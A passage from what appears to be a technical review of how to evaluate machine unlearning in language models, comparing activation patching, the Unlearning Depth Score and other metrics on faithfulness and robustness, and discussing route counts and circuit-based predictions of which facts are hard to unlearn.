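| 5 | not kept | not kept | – | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

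For patching, the a's add up to 4.25. Multiplying each by its ratio and adding the products gives 0 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.30 + 0.44 = 0.86, and 0.86/4.25 = 0.20. The same calculation for the output head gives 4.55/5.95 = 0.76. With all layers included, the paper's scores are 0.209 for patching and 0.801 for the output head, so the two methods give opposite results on whether the fact is mostly gone or mostly still there.

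The difference comes from the middle layers. At layer 13, the output head assigns a much lower probability to the right answer when given the unlearned model's activations than when given those of a model that never learned the fact. Missing knowledge alone wouldn't cause that gap, so unlearning seems to have changed the activations into a form that the output head can't decode but the original model's remaining layers still can. The two methods agree at layer 15, the last one, because no layers remain to do this decoding.

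Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe because the layers that read the activations learned to do so in ordinary training. But those layers belong to the original model, so a low score shows only that the knowledge is in a usable form. It doesn't show that the unlearned model's later layers can use it or that any prompt will bring it out. Patching also uses one wording of each question, so it doesn't measure how many other wordings would elicit the answer.

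### Testing the metrics

Researchers can check which measures of unlearning are reliable by testing them on models whose history they know. Dorna and colleagues proposed two criteria. Faithfulness is how well a metric separates models trained with the forget set from models trained without it. Robustness is whether the metric's result still holds after the unlearned model is compressed or briefly retrained.

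Lee and colleagues ran a revised version of this test on 20 metrics. To measure faithfulness, they used 30 models trained on data that included the forget set and 30 trained without it. Faithfulness is the chance that a metric correctly ranks two models picked at random, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Unlearning Depth Score reached 0.971, or about 874 of the 900 possible pairs ranked correctly.

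For robustness, they produced 150 unlearned models with eight methods. They tested each metric only on models that kept at least 80% of their general ability and that the metric itself classified as unlearned. For compression, they stored the weights with 4 bits each and calculated

Q = 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|),

where m and m′ are the metric's values before and after. For retraining, they trained both the unlearned and the retain-only model on the forget set for one epoch and calculated

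R = 1 − |Δ_unl − Δ_ret| / (|Δ_unl| + |Δ_ret|),

where each Δ is the resulting change in the metric. If it rises by 0.30 for the unlearned model and 0.10 for the retain-only one, R is 1 − 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, which is low if either is low. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression (Q) | Retraining (R) | Robustness | Overall |
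|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Output-head reading | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model completes correctly when given the beginning. The truth ratio compares the probability of the right answer with that of altered, wrong ones. The metric in the last row compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, which can change without any loss of knowledge.

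The depth score leads on faithfulness and robustness, but the evidence is narrow. All the models in this test are versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and all the facts are about *TOFU*'s fictitious authors. The models learned those facts just before unlearning, so the results may not carry over to knowledge from original training. A smaller check on models of up to 8 billion parameters, none of them unlearned, gave sensible results. For instance, models that had never seen half of the forget set scored between 0.455 and 0.496, depending on their size.

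Lee and colleagues also revised the test on which their own score ranked first. Dorna and colleagues' formulas penalise a metric only when it shows knowledge returning, while the revised ones penalise change in either direction. The change is reasonable because compression can garble a model's text and lower some scores without removing any knowledge. Still, results can differ greatly between versions of the test. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) followed the earlier approach with 13 metrics on a model that handles images and text. There, the truth ratio scored 0.992 for retraining, compared with 0.234 in the table, and the best overall metric was BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap.

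The depth score needs a retain-only model only to set its scale. Without one, an experimenter can skip the first step and average b over all layers and facts. Across the 150 models, this produced almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.994), but a single value no longer shows how close a model is to complete removal.

### Depth by type of question

Lee and colleagues broke down the depth score by question type for one model trained to answer "I don't know". Depth averaged 0.624 for the 21 yes/no questions, but 0.025 for names of people, 0.038 for titles, 0.042 for descriptions and 0.049 for biographical details. They suggest that the training reached deeper layers for yes/no questions because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes", while for a name or a title it changed only the output. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few yes/no questions and a retain-only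 model can often guess their answers.

The overall depth of 0.076 doesn't show this variation, and neither would a route count. If we treat each question type as a route and 1 − UDS as its residual access, access is 0.376 for yes/no questions and at least 0.951 for the other four types. At a threshold of 0.10, all five routes count as open.

The five types cover different facts, however, so they are not really routes to the same knowledge. The breakdown shows which facts the unlearning reached but not how many routes lead to a given fact, which is what a route count measures. An experimenter could combine the two by asking for one fact in several wordings and languages and calculating a depth score for each. If the score were 0.9 for the wording used in unlearning and 0.1 for the others, the removal would be deep on one route and shallow on the rest. An ordinary depth score, calculated only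 from the wording used in unlearning, would not show this difference.

### Putting a route count through the same test

Nobody appears to have tested a route count this way. None of the 12 metrics that Dorna and colleagues examined, the 20 that Lee and colleagues tested, or the 13 in *Open-MMUnlearning* counts routes. A few use a paraphrased answer or a jailbreak prompt, but each of these covers only one alternative route.

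A faithful count would be higher for models that had the knowledge than for those that never did. Suppose the count is zero for all 30 models trained without the forget set and above zero for 28 of the 30 trained with it. The other two also have a count of zero, so they tie with every model in the first group. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so faithfulness is (28 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 × 30)/900 = 0.967. That is close to the best published score, but it may not be hard to achieve, because nobody has tried to hide the knowledge in these 60 models. Dorna and colleagues also trained their models on the facts in varied formats, such as biographies and question-and-answer pairs, so a count that covers many formats has a good chance of including one that works.

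Compression is a problem for small counts. If the number of open routes rises from one to two, Q is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, but if it rises from 20 to 21, Q is 0.98. If it rises from zero to one, Q is 0, even if one route's residual access has only risen from 0.09 to 0.11. Averaging the count over several thresholds would reduce these jumps.

Retraining would probably be the hardest part of the test. If the count rises from 2 to 20 in the unlearned model and from 0 to 6 in the retain-only one, R is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The test is meant to check whether a verdict of successful unlearning was justified, so a count falls short if it misses knowledge that one more epoch of training would restore. This is true even if the counts before and after retraining are both correct because retraining opened the new routes. Representation rerouting would be a difficult case because it closes nearly all input routes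 while leaving the knowledge easy to restore. A count that also includes ablations and other internal changes should do better than one based on prompts alone.

Testing a route count this way would take considerable computation. Testing 60 models for faithfulness and 150 for robustness, with each of the 150 in three states, takes up to 510 evaluations. The depth score takes about 19 seconds per evaluation on one graphics processor, or less than three hours in total. Counting ten routes and testing whether they are separate takes ten interventions per evaluation, or up to 5,100 in total, with further measurements after each. Researchers could start with a sample of the more than 450 models that Dorna and colleagues have released.

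### Internal pathways before unlearning

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyze pathways inside the model before unlearning to predict which facts will be hard to remove. For each fact, they find a circuit, which consists of the connections between the model's components that matter most for producing the answer. They estimate a connection's importance from how much the output would change if the signal along it changed.

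They also need two reference circuits. They run unlearning repeatedly to find one group of facts that the model forgets easily and another that it keeps, and extract a circuit for each group. If a new fact's circuit has a similarity of s_E to the easy circuit and s_H to the hard one, its difficulty is

CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)).

With s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, so the fact should be fairly easy to unlearn.

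The prediction holds on *TOFU*. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 57.8 for the standard forget set, 43.7 for a set chosen to be hard and 61.1 for a set chosen to be easy. The easy circuits reuse a small number of connections, mostly in the earlier layers, while the hard circuits spread over more connections and include more that lead directly to the output. The difficulty score had almost no correlation with text length, so length doesn't explain the result.

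Cheng and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign that the model stores hard facts redundantly. If so, a fact with many internal pathways before unlearning should also keep many open routes afterwards. The experiments don't establish this. A circuit with many connections may contain several pathways that each suffice, or one long pathway that fails if any connection breaks, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish the two. Effectiveness here also means only that the model's text overlaps less with the correct answers, so a "hard" fact is one whose answer is difficult to suppress. The knowledge itself may not be difficult to remove. Ablating the pathways one at a time, and then in combination, would show how many suffice alone. Researchers could then compare that number with the number of routes still open after unlearning.
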